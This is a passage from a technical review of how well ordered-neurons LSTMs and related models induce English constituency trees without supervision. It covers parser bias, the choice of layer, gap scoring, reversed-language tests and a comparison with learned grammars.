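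The two-layer network, which Dyer and colleagues trained in 2019 for their critique of the parser, is an ordinary LSTM. It beat AWD-LSTM by 2.7 points, more than twice the ordered network's gain. Good prediction on this corpus therefore does not require ordered cells, and careful training of an ordinary network can matter more. Shen and colleagues also tested their network on grammatical judgements and logical inference.

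### Parsing scores by layer

Each of the three layers has its own master forget gate, so the network produces three trees per sentence. The table below gives mean unlabelled F1 over five runs, with the standard deviation in brackets, from the original paper and from Zhang's replication.

| | WSJ test, original | WSJ test, replication | WSJ10, original | WSJ10, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 20.0 (2.8) | 23.4 (2.1) | 35.2 (4.1) | 44.4 (3.0) |
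| Layer 2 | 47.7 (1.5) | 46.4 (1.8) | 65.1 (1.7) | 69.8 (1.9) |
| Layer 3 | 36.6 (3.3) | 31.7 (7.5) | 54.0 (3.9) | 54.1 (8.5) |
| Random trees | 18.4 | 20.3 | 31.7 | 39.3 |
| Right-branching trees | 39.8 | – | 56.6 | – |

The replication confirms the main result on the WSJ test set. The WSJ10 scores are harder to compare because random trees also score nearly eight points higher in the replication, which suggests that the sentences or the scoring differed.

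Only the second layer beats right-branching trees. It leads by 7.9 points on the WSJ test set, a little over a sixth of the gap between right-branching trees and the best possible binary trees. The third layer scores slightly below right-branching, and the first is barely better than chance. The second layer's trees have an average depth of 5.6 on these sentences, compared with 12.4 for right-branching trees, so it is not simply producing right-branching trees. But the first layer's trees also have an average depth of 5.6, so a plausible depth is little evidence that a tree is correct.

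Shen and colleagues reported that the second layer scored 47.7 on the WSJ test set, the best unsupervised result and about ten points above the PRPN's 37.4. Much of that gap may have come from tuning or scoring, because Kim and colleagues later tuned a PRPN on annotated trees and it averaged 47.3. In the original comparison, the PRPN scored higher on WSJ10, at 70.5 against 65.1.

### Choosing the layer

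Getting the figure of 47.7 requires knowing to use the second layer. Shen and colleagues chose their network by its performance as a language model and reported scores for all three layers. But perplexity is measured for the whole network, so it cannot show which layer to use, and the scores that favor the second layer depend on hand-made trees. Picking a layer at random would give an average F1 of 34.8 on the WSJ test set and 51.4 on WSJ10, both below the scores for right-branching trees.

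Shen and colleagues suggest that the first layer is too close to the input words and the last too close to the predictions, so both capture mostly local information. If so, it would be reasonable to choose the middle layer in advance. They did not test this explanation, for example by training networks with more layers.

Htut, Cho and Bowman (2019), in *Inducing Constituency Trees through Neural Machine Translation*, show how far the middle-layer rule holds. They trained the ordered-neurons LSTM both as a language model and as the part of a translation system that produces the English output. The table gives the median F1 over five runs against a supervised parser's trees.

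| Training task | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model on English text | 20.4 | 38.1 | 27.4 |
| German–English translation, words | 42.4 | 28.5 | 19.7 |
| German–English translation, parts of words | 36.7 | 24.2 | 28.7 |
| Chinese–English translation, words | 23.1 | 47.0 | 15.0 |
| Chinese–English translation, parts of words | 41.9 | 29.2 | 29.4 |

In the language model, the second layer was best in all five runs. In translation, the best layer varied from run to run, though the first layer had the highest median in three of the four settings. Htut and colleagues conclude that a single layer's score may be a poor guide to how much syntax the whole network has learned.

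They also trained a language model on WSJ text but failed to reproduce the published perplexity, reaching only 81.1. The median scores of its layers on the WSJ test set were 21.9, 20.5 and 25.1, close to the 21.3 of random trees. The second layer's advantage therefore depends on training settings as well as architecture. The failed run is not evidence against the original score, which Zhang reproduced.

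Choosing one of three layers takes very little information from the annotated trees. The second layer led by 11 points, so a few annotated sentences would probably be enough to identify it. *On the Role of Supervision in Unsupervised Constituency Parsing* (Shi, Livescu and Gimpel, 2020) measured how much such information can improve parsing scores. They tuned several models with different numbers of annotated sentences and scored them on the WSJ test set.

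| Model | No trees | 15 trees | 1,700 trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered-neurons LSTM | 39.0 | 51.5 | 52.0 |
| PRPN | 42.4 | 44.6 | 44.9 |
| DIORA | 46.6 | 47.7 | 48.0 |
| Compound grammar | 39.2 | 39.2 | 39.2 |

When Shi and colleagues used no trees, they tuned the ordered-neurons LSTM by perplexity alone, and it had the lowest score of the four models. Tuning with fifteen trees raised its score by 12.5 points, far more than it raised any other model's. The gain is about as large as the difference in score between the second and third layers, but the choice of layer may not be the reason, because the main text does not list the layer among the tuned settings.

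When annotated trees are used to choose a model, it is fair to compare that model with a supervised parser trained on the same trees. With 15 trees, ten for training and five for tuning, the parser scored 42.1. It scored 52.5 when Shi and colleagues created extra training sentences by swapping constituents between the annotated sentences. With 55 trees, it scored 55.5 even without the extra sentences. The ordered-neurons LSTM therefore has an advantage only when annotated trees are extremely scarce.

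Agreement between runs could be used to choose a layer without annotated trees. Shi and colleagues suggest stability across random starts as a criterion for selecting models, and Zhang measured it by scoring the trees from each run against those from the others. On the WSJ test set, the average F1 between runs was 65.7 for the second layer, 56.5 for the first and 38.1 for the third. Choosing the layer with the highest agreement would therefore have given the second, which is the right one.

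Stability does not imply accuracy, however. The first layer was more stable than the third but matched the linguists' trees less well, and a method that always returned right-branching trees would be perfectly stable. Still, the result makes it less likely that the second layer scored highest of the three only by chance.

### Fixed levels and fixed ranks

Shen and colleagues presented ordered cells as a way to avoid the fixed depth of the multiscale network, whose three-layer version has only two boundary detectors. A single layer of the ordered-neurons LSTM can erase its cells up to any of 115 points, and the number of points it uses can vary from sentence to sentence. The paper compares this with nested dropout, a 2014 training method that switches off a randomly chosen unit and all the units after it. The ordered-neurons LSTM instead computes the cut-off from the text.

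Htut and colleagues point out that the number of ranks still limits the depth of the hierarchy. They suggest this may be why their ordered-neurons translation system did worse than an ordinary LSTM on sentences of more than 40 words. The limit is unlikely to have mattered much for the WSJ trees, since even right-branching trees there have an average depth of only 12.4, far below the limit of 115.

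The extra flexibility makes the structure less explicit. The ordered-neurons LSTM produces only a graded score at each word, and a greedy parser turns these scores into constituents. The constituents therefore depend on the parser as well as the network, unlike the multiscale network's boundaries.

*Hierarchically Gated Recurrent Neural Network for Sequence Modeling* (Qin, Yang and Zhong, 2023) later used cumax to order whole layers, by setting a minimum value for the forget gates in each one. The minimum is zero in the lowest layer and rises towards the top. This lets lower layers handle short-term patterns and upper layers long-term ones, as *HGRN2* (2024) also explains. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the network had a test perplexity of 24.82, almost the same as the 24.78 of a transformer of similar size.

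That design keeps ordered timescales but gives up the idea that motivated the ordered-neurons LSTM. With four layers and equal softmax values, a cell in the top layer would keep at least three quarters of its content at every step, so the network could not clear the cell when a clause ended.

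## An ordinary LSTM read with the same parser

The trees of the ordered-neurons LSTM are evidence for its architecture only if an ordinary LSTM, read with the same greedy parser, produces worse ones. Dyer and colleagues made this comparison in 2019. They also found that the parser cannot produce every possible tree and that it favours right-branching trees, as English also tends to branch right.

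### The forget gates of a plain LSTM

Dyer and colleagues used their two-layer LSTM with 950 units, which had about as many parameters as the ordered-neurons LSTM and predicted Penn Treebank better. They selected it by validation perplexity, without using any trees. At each word they summed the forget gates to measure how much the network erased. In the usual notation, where a gate value of 1 keeps a cell, the amount erased is

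$$s_t = \sum_j \left(1 - f_t^j\right)$$

The sum covers the cells of one layer or both. It measures how much the network erased at a word, but not which cells it erased. Speech researchers had already tried a similar method, using changes in a recurrent network's gates to find the boundaries between speech sounds.

Dyer and colleagues then ran the same greedy parser that Shen and colleagues had used on the sums. They also tried a mirrored version, in which the highest-scoring word joins the group on its left instead of its right. The table gives unlabelled F1.

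| Network | Parser | WSJ10 | WSJ test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered-neurons LSTM, layer 2 | Original | 65.1 | 47.7 |
| Ordinary LSTM, layer 1 | Original | 58.4 | 43.7 |
| Ordinary LSTM, layer 2 | Original | 58.4 | 45.1 |
| Ordinary LSTM, both layers | Original | 60.1 | 47.0 |
| Ordinary LSTM, layer 1 | Mirrored | 43.8 | 31.8 |
| Ordinary LSTM, layer 2 | Mirrored | 47.4 | 35.1 |
| Ordinary LSTM, both layers | Mirrored | 46.3 | 33.8 |
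| Right-branching trees | – | 56.6 | 39.8 |

On the WSJ test set, the two networks differ by 0.7 points, less than half the standard deviation between runs of the ordered network. On WSJ10, the ordered network leads by five points, about three standard deviations. Dyer and colleagues call the ordinary LSTM "slightly worse" on WSJ10, but this understates the gap, which is larger than the ordinary LSTM's 3.5-point lead over right-branching trees. Ordered cells may therefore help with short sentences.

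The ordinary LSTM also avoids the problem of choosing a layer. With the original parser, each of its two layers beats right-branching trees, as does their sum, whereas only one of the ordered network's three layers does. The ordinary LSTM would be the safer choice without annotated trees to identify that layer.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the ordering, because the ordinary LSTM also had one fewer layer, different regularisation and a better perplexity. Its parsing scores are reported without any measure of variation between runs. A network identical to the ordered one except for the master gates would have been a stricter control. But the result does show that a network can score about 47 on the WSJ test set without ordered cells.

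### A tree the parser cannot return

Dyer and colleagues illustrate the parser's limits with the sentence *some trees grow branches leftwards* and this tree:

[ [some trees] [[grow branches] leftwards] ]

To build it, the parser would have to make two splits:

1. It would have to split the sentence between *trees* and *grow*. The parser splits just before the highest-scoring word, so *grow* would need the highest score in the sentence.
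2. It would then have to split the group *grow branches leftwards* just before *leftwards*. For that, *leftwards* would need a higher score than *grow*.

No set of scores meets both conditions. If *grow* has the highest score in the sentence, it also has the highest score in its new group, and the parser separates it from the other two words:

[ [some trees] [grow [branches leftwards]] ]

If *leftwards* has the highest score instead, the parser splits it off first. The closest tree it can then return is

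[ [[some trees] [grow branches]] leftwards ]

Both trees contain two of the three correct phrases, so the best possible F1 for this sentence is 66.7.

The same conflict arises whenever a phrase of two or more words comes before a group that begins with a phrase of two or more words. When a tree is written with round brackets, leaving single words unbracketed, this pattern appears as ")((". Dyer and colleagues prove that the parser never returns a tree containing this string, and outline a proof that it can return every other binary tree.

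An ordinary sentence like *In September factory payrolls fell* has this pattern if *factory payrolls fell* forms a group after *in September*. The problem is often smaller in practice because the treebank's trees are flatter than binary ones. If the annotators put *in September*, *factory payrolls* and *fell* side by side, the parser can still find both two-word phrases by first splitting off *fell*.

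Longer sentences have many more unreachable trees.

| Words | Binary trees | Trees the parser can return | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| 5 | 14 | 13 | 93% |
| 10 | 4,862 | 2,327 | 48% |
| 20 | 1,767,263,190 | 172,431,935 | 10% |

The total number of binary trees is a Catalan number, from a well-known sequence in combinatorics. Let $R(n)$ be the number of trees that the parser can return for $n$ words. It is 1 for sentences of one or two words. For longer sentences, the formula that Dyer and colleagues print amounts to:

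$$R(n) = 2R(n-1) + \sum_{k=2}^{n-1} R(n-k)\,R(k-1)$$

The first term covers sentences in which the first or last word has the highest score, and the sum covers those in which a word $k$ in between does. The formula counts some trees twice. For three words it gives $2 + 1 = 3$, although only two binary trees exist. If the second word has the highest score, the parser leaves the first word alone on the left, and it can return the same tree when the first word does.

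The term for $k=2$ is therefore superfluous. It has the same value as the last term, $k=n-1$, so stopping the sum at $n-2$ corrects the total:

$$R(3) = 2, \qquad R(4) = 2 \times 2 + 1 = 5, \qquad R(5) = 2 \times 5 + 2 + 1 = 13$$

The corrected counts match sequence *A082582* in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). The entry's approximation for large $n$ implies that each additional word multiplies the number of reachable trees by about 3.4. The total number of trees grows by a factor of about 4, so the reachable share falls by about 15 per cent with each word. That is much faster than the logarithmic decline Dyer and colleagues describe.

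### The lean to the right

A three-word sentence is enough to show the parser's branching bias. Suppose the scores are random, so that each word is equally likely to score highest. If the first word scores highest, the parser splits it off and groups the other two. If the second word does, the parser splits just before it, which gives the same tree. The parser groups the first two words only if the third scores highest. Random scores therefore produce the right-branching tree two times out of three.

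Dyer and colleagues find that in longer sentences, too, random scores make a group of a given length twice as likely at the end as at the beginning. In "Factory payrolls fell in September", the parser would group *in September* with probability 2/3 but *factory payrolls* with probability only 1/3. If all 14 binary trees were equally likely, both probabilities would be 5/14. The mirrored parser has the opposite bias.

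To see how much this matters for F1, Dyer and colleagues simulated random trees for the treebank sentences.

| Trees | WSJ10 | WSJ test |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores, original parser | 37.5 | 19.9 |
| All binary trees equally likely | 33.7 | 18.3 |
| Random scores, mirrored parser | 31.6 | 16.8 |

So the original parser gains 3.8 points on WSJ10 and 1.6 on the WSJ test set when the scores carry no information. On English, its bias towards right-branching trees evidently helps more than its inability to return certain trees hurts.

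The same diagnosis works for other parsers. *Neural Generative Rhetorical Structure Parsing* (2019), which parses whole texts instead of sentences, also isolates the search algorithm's bias by removing any preference from the scores. The search was biased toward left-branching trees, more strongly in longer texts.

### How much the parser contributes

Dyer and colleagues conclude that a parser biased towards English structures can make LSTMs seem "more syntactically" capable than they are. The random-score results support only a weak version of this claim. On the WSJ test set, the trained LSTM does 27 points better than random scores fed to the same parser, so the parser's bias alone explains little of the LSTM's 47.0.

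Using the mirrored parser lowers the LSTM's score by 13.2 points on the WSJ test set and 13.8 on WSJ10. With random scores, the two parsers differ by only 3.1 and 5.9 points. The bias might matter more when the scores are informative, but mirroring the parser also moves the boundaries.

Because a network clears a finished phrase only at the next word, high forgetting at *fell* in the example sentence suggests a boundary before *fell*, which is where the original parser puts it. The mirrored parser puts the boundary after *fell* and returns

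[ [[factory payrolls] fell] [in September] ]

This tree has an F1 of 66.7, even though the scores were ideal for the original parser. Some of the 13 points therefore probably come from reading the scores one word out of place. The LSTM still reaches an F1 of 33.8 with the mirrored parser, twice the result for random scores, so its gates carry some information about phrases whichever direction the parser favors.

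Dyer and colleagues did not run the mirrored parser on the ordered-neurons LSTM. Both networks had the same help from the original parser, so comparing their scores of 47.0 and 47.7 is reasonably fair. But one score could depend on that help more than the other.

### Scoring the gaps between words

The parser's problems arise because the word that triggers a split stays in one of the two resulting groups, where it still has the highest score. Dyer and colleagues propose scoring either the gaps between words or whole spans. Once the parser splits at a gap, that gap lies outside both groups, so it cannot affect later splits.

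They thought that an ordinary network offered no obvious quantity for scoring gaps. Forget depth is a fairly natural candidate, however, because the amount erased at a word can serve as the score of the gap just before it. For *some trees grow branches leftwards*, invented gap scores might be:

| some – trees | trees – grow | grow – branches | branches – leftwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

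The parser first splits at 0.9, between *trees* and *grow*. Only 0.2 and 0.5 remain in the right-hand group, so it splits before *leftwards* and returns the tree that could not be produced before. It can return any binary tree, and reversing the scores reverses the tree.

In *Exploiting Syntactic Structure for Better Language Modeling*, Du, Lin and colleagues (2020) trained an ordered-neurons LSTM and applied gap scoring to it. They also trained a version with an additional output that learned distances from hand-made trees. The last column below gives the ratio of words that are left children in the tree to words that are right children, so a higher number means the tree leans more to the right.

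| Scores | Parser | WSJ10 | WSJ test | Left children per right child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from text alone | Original | 69.5 | 44.2 | 2.09 |
| Learned from text alone | Gap scoring | 63.2 | 39.0 | 1.08 |
| Learned from hand-made trees | Original | 65.7 | 45.5 | 5.07 |
| Learned from hand-made trees | Gap scoring | 77.6 | 61.3 | 2.81 |
| Linguists' trees, made binary | – | 88.1 | 85.6 | 2.92 |

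With gap scoring, which does not favour right-branching trees, the network trained on text alone scored 5.2 points lower on the WSJ test set. Its score of 39.0 was just below the right-branching baseline's 39.8, so it lost its lead on sentences of all lengths. This is the most damaging result for the original parsing claim. On WSJ10, the network still led the baseline by 6.6 points.

The ratio in the last column explains the difference. With gap scoring, the network's trees hardly lean to the right, so most of the lean in its original trees came from the parser. But the new trees still score 39.0, about twice as much as random trees, without the lean that gives right-branching trees their 39.8. The network must have learned something about where phrases begin and end, though not that English generally branches to the right.

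When the scores were learned from hand-made trees, the original parser did 15.8 points worse than gap scoring on the WSJ test set. Its bias can compensate for weak scores on English, but it prevents good scores from producing good trees. Some of this loss may come from a mismatch, since the training distances described gaps rather than words.

Du and colleagues did not test an ordinary LSTM. If gap scoring also lowered its score by about five points, it would score about 42, slightly above right-branching trees, but the drop might be different.

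Gap scoring also makes it possible to add a branching bias in a controlled way. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2020), in *Are Pre-trained Language Models Aware of Phrases?*, did this with eight transformers, networks that relate words to one another through attention instead of a recurrent state. They scored each gap by how much the attention or the internal vectors of the two neighbouring words differed, and chose the measure and layer for each network on validation sentences. They then added a bonus that shrinks steadily from the first gap to the last. For a sentence with $m$ gaps, the new score of gap $i$ is

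$$\hat{d}_i = d_i + \lambda\,\bar{d}\left(1 - \frac{i-1}{m-1}\right)$$

where $\bar{d}$ is the average gap score and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the bonus. Higher scores near the beginning make the parser split off the first words early, which produces right-branching trees.

Without the bonus, only one of the eight networks beat the right-branching baseline of 39.4 on the WSJ test set, scoring 40.1. With $\lambda = 1.5$, all eight beat it, gaining between 2.9 and 10.2 points. The best rose from 40.1 to 48.3, slightly above the score of the ordered-neurons LSTM's second layer with the original parser. The bonus depends only on a gap's position and the average score, so the gains came from a fact about English that the researchers supplied. Training still mattered, because a transformer with random weights scored about 20 without the bonus.

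*Unsupervised Parsing via Constituency Tests* scores every span by changing the sentence, for instance by replacing the span with a pronoun, and using a neural network to classify whether the result is grammatical. It then picks the binary tree with the highest total score. The method avoids the greedy parser's restrictions, but its scores do not come from the gates of a recurrent language model, so its success is not evidence about either LSTM.

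Dyer and colleagues accept language-specific biases in a system that only needs to parse well, but not in a comparison meant to explain how children discover structure in any language. Maveli and Cohen (2021), in *Co-training an Unsupervised Constituency Parser with Weak Supervision*, say openly that their parser starts from the known branching direction of a language. It reaches an F1 of 63.1 on English. The greedy parser was a problem because it supplied a similar hint that nobody had declared.

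### Reversed languages

Random scores can reveal a bias in the parser, but a bias can also come from the numbers given to the parser or from the network that produced them. Comparing English with a left-branching language such as Japanese would not isolate it, because the two differ in much more than branching direction. Li, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *On the Branching Bias of Syntax Extracted from Pre-trained Language Models*, therefore reversed the word order of English and trained new language models on the reversed text. The example sentence becomes "September in fell payrolls factory", with the tree

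[ [[September in] fell] [payrolls factory] ]

They define the branching gap as the F1 on the original language minus the F1 on the reversed one:

$$B = F_1(\text{original}) - F_1(\text{reversed})$$

A positive gap on English indicates a preference for right-branching trees. On the example sentence, right-branching trees score 66.7 in the original order and 33.3 in reverse, so their gap is 33.3 points. A method with no preference should have a gap close to zero.

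Li and colleagues tested a parser alone by giving it random scores. They tested a feature (the kind of information taken from a network) by filling it with random values and using an unbiased parser. They tested a network by combining it with an unbiased feature and an unbiased parser. The table gives corpus-level F1 on English, so the scores are not directly comparable with the sentence-level scores in other studies.

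| Part tested | English | Reversed English | Branching gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parser: gap scoring | 18.30 | 18.27 | +0.03 |
| Parser: MART | 26.11 | 15.41 | +10.70 |
| Feature: internal vectors | 18.39 | 18.29 | +0.10 |
| Feature: attention to all words | 18.33 | 18.38 | −0.05 |
| Feature: attention to earlier words only | 20.44 | 13.17 | +7.27 |
| Network: BERT | 24.93 | 25.23 | −0.30 |
| Network: GPT-2 | 23.85 | 26.09 | −2.24 |
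| Network: ordinary LSTM | 28.72 | 26.22 | +2.50 |
| Right-branching trees | 35.82 | 10.40 | +25.42 |

The published table prints the gap for internal vectors as −0.10, but the two scores beside it give +0.10.

The greedy parser used with the ordered-neurons LSTM had a gap of +3.22. This is close to the result of simulations by Dyer and colleagues, in which the original parser scored 3.1 points higher than the mirrored one on the WSJ test set. When the scores are random, reversing the sentences is equivalent to mirroring the parser.

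MART, a parser from a study of BERT, had a much larger bias. With random scores it reached 26.1 on English, nearly eight points above random trees. With scores from a trained BERT it reached 35.8, the same as right-branching trees, but only 19.5 on reversed English. A reader who saw only the English score could easily mistake the parser's bias for BERT's knowledge of syntax.

Features can favour one branching direction even before a network is trained. In GPT-2, each word attends only to itself and the words before it, so the first word puts all its attention on itself, the second divides its attention between two words, and so on. With random weights, neighbouring words near the beginning therefore tend to differ more in their attention than those near the end. A gap-scoring parser splits first where the difference is largest, so it produces right-branching trees.

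These separate biases do not simply add up in a complete system. Li and colleagues measured a gap of −5.20 for GPT-2 when they used gap scoring and chose the feature by validation score. That feature was evidently attention to earlier words, since the internal vectors gave a different score. Random values of it produce trees that lean to the right, yet the trained network's trees fit reversed English better.

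A gap in a trained network may also have a cause other than bias. English prepositions come before the phrases they introduce, but in reversed English they come after them. A network that reads from left to right therefore has different information at the same phrase boundary in the two languages, which may lead it to parse one of them better. Random scores don't have this problem. BERT, which reads in both directions, had almost no gap, but the other two gaps may partly be noise, since GPT-2's score on ordinary English alone varied by about 1.5 points between training runs.

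For the ordinary LSTM, the scores are more informative than the gap. With an unbiased parser and feature, the LSTM beat random trees by about ten points on English and eight on reversed English. It scored seven points below right-branching trees on English, but averaged 27.5 over both word orders, compared with their 23.1. The LSTM had therefore learned some phrase structure that does not depend on a built-in direction. But these scores come from its internal vectors, and Li and colleagues did not repeat the test with the forget gates that had produced the score of 47.0.

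## The ordered-neurons trees across restarts, phrase types and languages

Networks with the same overall F1 can find very different phrases. For example, one might recover most noun phrases but few clauses, and another the reverse. To find out which phrases contributed to the ordered-neurons LSTM's score, Zhang trained it from five random starts and compared the second layer's trees with one another and with the linguists' trees.

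### Agreement between restarts

The F1 between two networks' trees, averaged over the ten pairs of networks, was 65.7 on the WSJ test set, compared with 24.8 for random trees. On WSJ10 the figures were 82.1 and 40.7. Two binary trees of the same sentence have the same number of phrases, so this F1 is the proportion of phrases the two trees share.

The networks' trees therefore matched one another much more closely than they matched the linguists' trees, against which they averaged 46.4 on the WSJ test set. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the networks' binary trees can match one another perfectly but cannot score 100 against the treebank's flatter trees. But the gap is large enough to suggest that the networks share many of their errors, which would then come from the design, the training text or the parser rather than the random starting weights.

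In their study of compound grammars, Kim and colleagues found an agreement of 71.3 across four runs of an ordered-neurons LSTM they tuned for parsing. This was lower than the PRPN's 82.3 but slightly higher than the 65 to 67 of the grammars they trained.

Across runs, the standard deviation of Zhang's F1 scores was only 1.8 points, but it was 5.5 points for the share of noun phrases found and 8.5 for subordinate clauses.

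### Accuracy by phrase type

The accuracy for a phrase type is its recall, meaning the share of phrases of that type in the linguists' trees that also appear in the model's trees. Precision cannot be calculated for each type because the models' phrases have no labels.

Shen and colleagues reported accuracies for noun, prepositional and adjective phrases and for interjections. The second layer found no interjections. They used only the run with the best F1, and Shen reprinted the figures in 2022. The original paper gave no figures by phrase type for right-branching trees. The figures for right-branching and random trees in the table below come from the 2020 study of transformers by Kim and colleagues.

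| Phrase type | Random trees | Right-branching trees | Second layer, best original run | Second layer, mean of Zhang's runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun phrase | 23 | 24 | 61.4 | 56.8 |
| Verb phrase | 12 | 71 | – | 55.5 |
| Prepositional phrase | 18 | 42 | 55.4 | 52.8 |
| Adjective phrase | 23 | 27 | 46.2 | 44.9 |
| Adverb phrase | 28 | 38 | – | 44.8 |
| Subordinate clause | 8 | 68 | – | 20.8 |

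Zhang used the treebank's validation section instead of the test set and left out phrases that span a whole sentence, since every parser gets those right. The comparison across columns is still reasonable, because Zhang's random trees scored within about two points of the table's random trees for every phrase type.

The network found more than twice as many noun phrases as right-branching trees did. Right-branching trees miss most noun phrases because, as *Unsupervised Grammar Induction with Depth-bounded PCFG* (2018) points out, a noun phrase is often the left-hand part of a larger constituent. The network did worse than right-branching trees on verb phrases and subordinate clauses.

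In the test set of the compound-grammar study, noun phrases make up 38.5 per cent of the linguists' constituents, verb phrases 21.7, prepositional phrases 14.6, subordinate clauses 4.8 and adjective phrases only 1.7. When recall is weighted by these frequencies, Zhang's networks gain about 13 points over right-branching trees from noun phrases and less than two from prepositional phrases, but lose about three on verb phrases and about two on subordinate clauses. The network's lead over right-branching trees thus comes mostly from noun phrases. Its high accuracy on adjective phrases, which Shen and colleagues also highlight, hardly affects the total.

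In the original figures, the third layer's best F1 was nine points lower than the second layer's, though its accuracy was not far below on noun phrases (57.5), prepositional phrases (47.2) and adjective phrases (44.8). Most of the F1 gap must therefore come from other types of constituent, probably verb phrases and clauses.

### Errors inside noun phrases

One of Zhang's examples is the sentence "The interest-only securities were priced at N to yield N %", where N stands for a number. The network's tree is

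[ [[The interest-only] securities] [were  [to [[yield N] %]]]] ]

and the linguists' tree, which Zhang converted to binary form, is

[ [The [interest-only securities]] ] [to [yield [N %]]]] ]

The two trees share six of their nine spans, for an F1 of 66.7. They differ in three places:

- The network groups *the* with *interest-only* instead of grouping *interest-only* with *securities*. The usual scoring would not penalise this choice, because the treebank normally leaves such a noun phrase flat.
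- The network separates *were* from everything after it. If Zhang used the published greedy parser, as the close match with the published scores suggests, some error here was unavoidable, because the linguists' tree is one of those that this parser cannot return.
- The network groups *yield* with the number and leaves out the percent sign. This error breaks up a real phrase, and neither the parser nor the scoring explains it.

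The treebank does mark some structure inside longer noun phrases, and the network did badly on it. In *the white shirt and blue jeans*, the treebank brackets *white shirt* and *blue jeans* separately. The network found 26.9 per cent of such phrases, compared with 17.1 per cent for random trees. In *Secretary of State James Baker*, the treebank brackets *Secretary of State*. The network found only 5.9 per cent of these, compared with 21.5 per cent for random trees. Zhang looked through the network's trees and saw no pattern in how it split these phrases, but accuracy so far below chance on the second type suggests a systematic error, though both types are rare.

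Zhang attributes the failure to the training task. The network learns only to predict the next word, so it should keep what helps predict later words and erase the rest. Forget depth would then be greatest where the earlier words are least useful for prediction, which need not be where a constituent ends. After *white shirt and*, the words *white shirt* are still useful because they suggest that another colour and garment will follow. The network would therefore erase little at *blue*, and the parser would miss the boundary.

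This explanation is plausible, but Zhang did not test it, and it cannot account for every error of this kind. The model in *Neural Bi-Lexicalized PCFG Induction* (2021) makes a similar mistake with *a rough market*, grouping *a* with *rough* first. That model is a grammar that assigns probabilities to whole trees and has no memory to erase from left to right.

### High splits before verbs

Zhang's second finding concerns subordinate clauses. In one sentence ending in "before prices stabilize", the linguists' tree treats these three words as a clause:

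[ … [before [prices stabilize]] ]

The network's forget depth was greatest at *stabilize*, so the parser split there first:

[ [ … [before prices]] stabilize ]

No phrase in this tree consists of exactly the three words of the clause. The parser would find the clause only if the depth at *before* exceeded the depth at *stabilize*.

Zhang drew 30 subordinate clauses at random and checked where each of the five networks placed its highest split, which could fall inside the clause or at either outer edge. The highest split in the linguists' trees is always at an edge.

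| Network | Just before the verb | At an edge of the clause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 70.0% | 20.0% |
| 3 | 70.0% | 16.7% |
| 4 | 73.3% | 16.7% |
| 5 | 66.7% | 30.0% |

Over all five networks, the highest split came just before the verb in 111 of the 150 cases and at an edge in 28. The tendency to split before verbs also helps to explain the good score on verb phrases, since a phrase that starts with a verb gets a high split at its left edge. Questions such as *did prices fall*, which also usually start with a verb, had the highest accuracy of any type, 77.8 per cent. That is seven out of nine, rounded, so there may have been very few questions.

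Zhang suspects that left-to-right prediction is the cause here too. A word such as *after* can introduce a clause or only a short phrase, as in *after 2 hours*, and the network processes it before the words that distinguish the two. A verb, by contrast, almost always marks the start of a verb phrase.

If this is right, the network has learned a useful fact about English, but forget depth does not measure what Shen and colleagues intended. They interpreted a large depth as a sign that a large constituent had ended. At *stabilize*, the only phrase that has just ended is the one-word noun phrase *prices*, but the network erases more there than at *before*. A verb seems to trigger deep erasing in main and nested clauses alike, so the ordering of the cells does not reliably separate the two levels.

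### Comparison with learned grammars

Kim and colleagues compared the ordered-neurons LSTM with a more traditional method that learns an explicit grammar. A probabilistic context-free grammar (PCFG) is a set of rules that rewrite one symbol as others, each with a probability. One such rule might rewrite a noun phrase as a determiner and a noun. The probability of a tree $t$ is the product of the probabilities $\pi_r$ of its rules, and the probability of a sentence $x$ is the sum over all its possible trees:

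$$p(x) = \sum_{t} \prod_{r \in t} \pi_r$$

Their grammar starts with 30 phrase symbols and 60 word classes, none of which has an assigned meaning. Training raises the probability of the sentences in the text and uses no annotated trees. After training, an exact search returns a tree, so the grammar does not need the greedy parser. In the neural PCFG, a neural network computes the rule probabilities. The compound PCFG adds a vector for each sentence that adjusts them to that sentence.

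To make the comparison fair, Kim and colleagues tuned the ordered-neurons LSTM and the PRPN for parsing alone, using F1 on annotated validation sentences. They used the same kind of score to choose some of the grammars' settings. The table gives the mean F1 over four runs and the F1 of the best run.

| Model | English, mean | Chinese, mean | English, best run | Chinese, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
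| Ordered-neurons LSTM, tuned | 48.1 | 25.4 | 50.0 | 25.7 |
| PRPN, tuned | 47.3 | 30.4 | 47.9 | 31.5 |
| Neural PCFG | 50.8 | 25.7 | 52.6 | 29.5 |
| Compound PCFG | 55.2 | 36.0 | 60.1 | 39.8 |
| Right-branching trees | 39.5 | 20.0 | – | – |
| Random trees | 19.2 | 15.7 | 19.5 | 16.0 |

On English, tuning raised the ordered network's mean score only from the published 47.7 to 48.1. The network beat right-branching trees by 5.4 points on test sentences of up to ten words and by 8.6 on the whole test set, so its lead does not depend on short sentences. The compound PCFG scored about seven points higher than the ordered network.

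However, a grammar is not always better. A PCFG with a separately learned number for each rule scored below 35 on English, even after a thorough search for good settings. Kim and colleagues also found that their neural grammars were quite sensitive to the network design, the grammar size and the optimisation method.

The next table gives the share of phrases of each type that the models recovered on the English test set.

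| Phrase type | Ordered-neurons LSTM | PRPN | Neural PCFG | Compound PCFG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun phrase | 64.5 | 59.2 | 71.2 | 74.7 |
| Verb phrase | 41.0 | 46.7 | 33.8 | 41.7 |
| Prepositional phrase | 54.4 | 57.2 | 58.8 | 68.8 |
| Adjective phrase | 38.1 | 44.3 | 32.5 | 40.4 |
| Adverb phrase | 31.6 | 32.8 | 45.5 | 52.5 |
| Subordinate clause | 51.2 | 50.0 | 52.5 | 56.1 |

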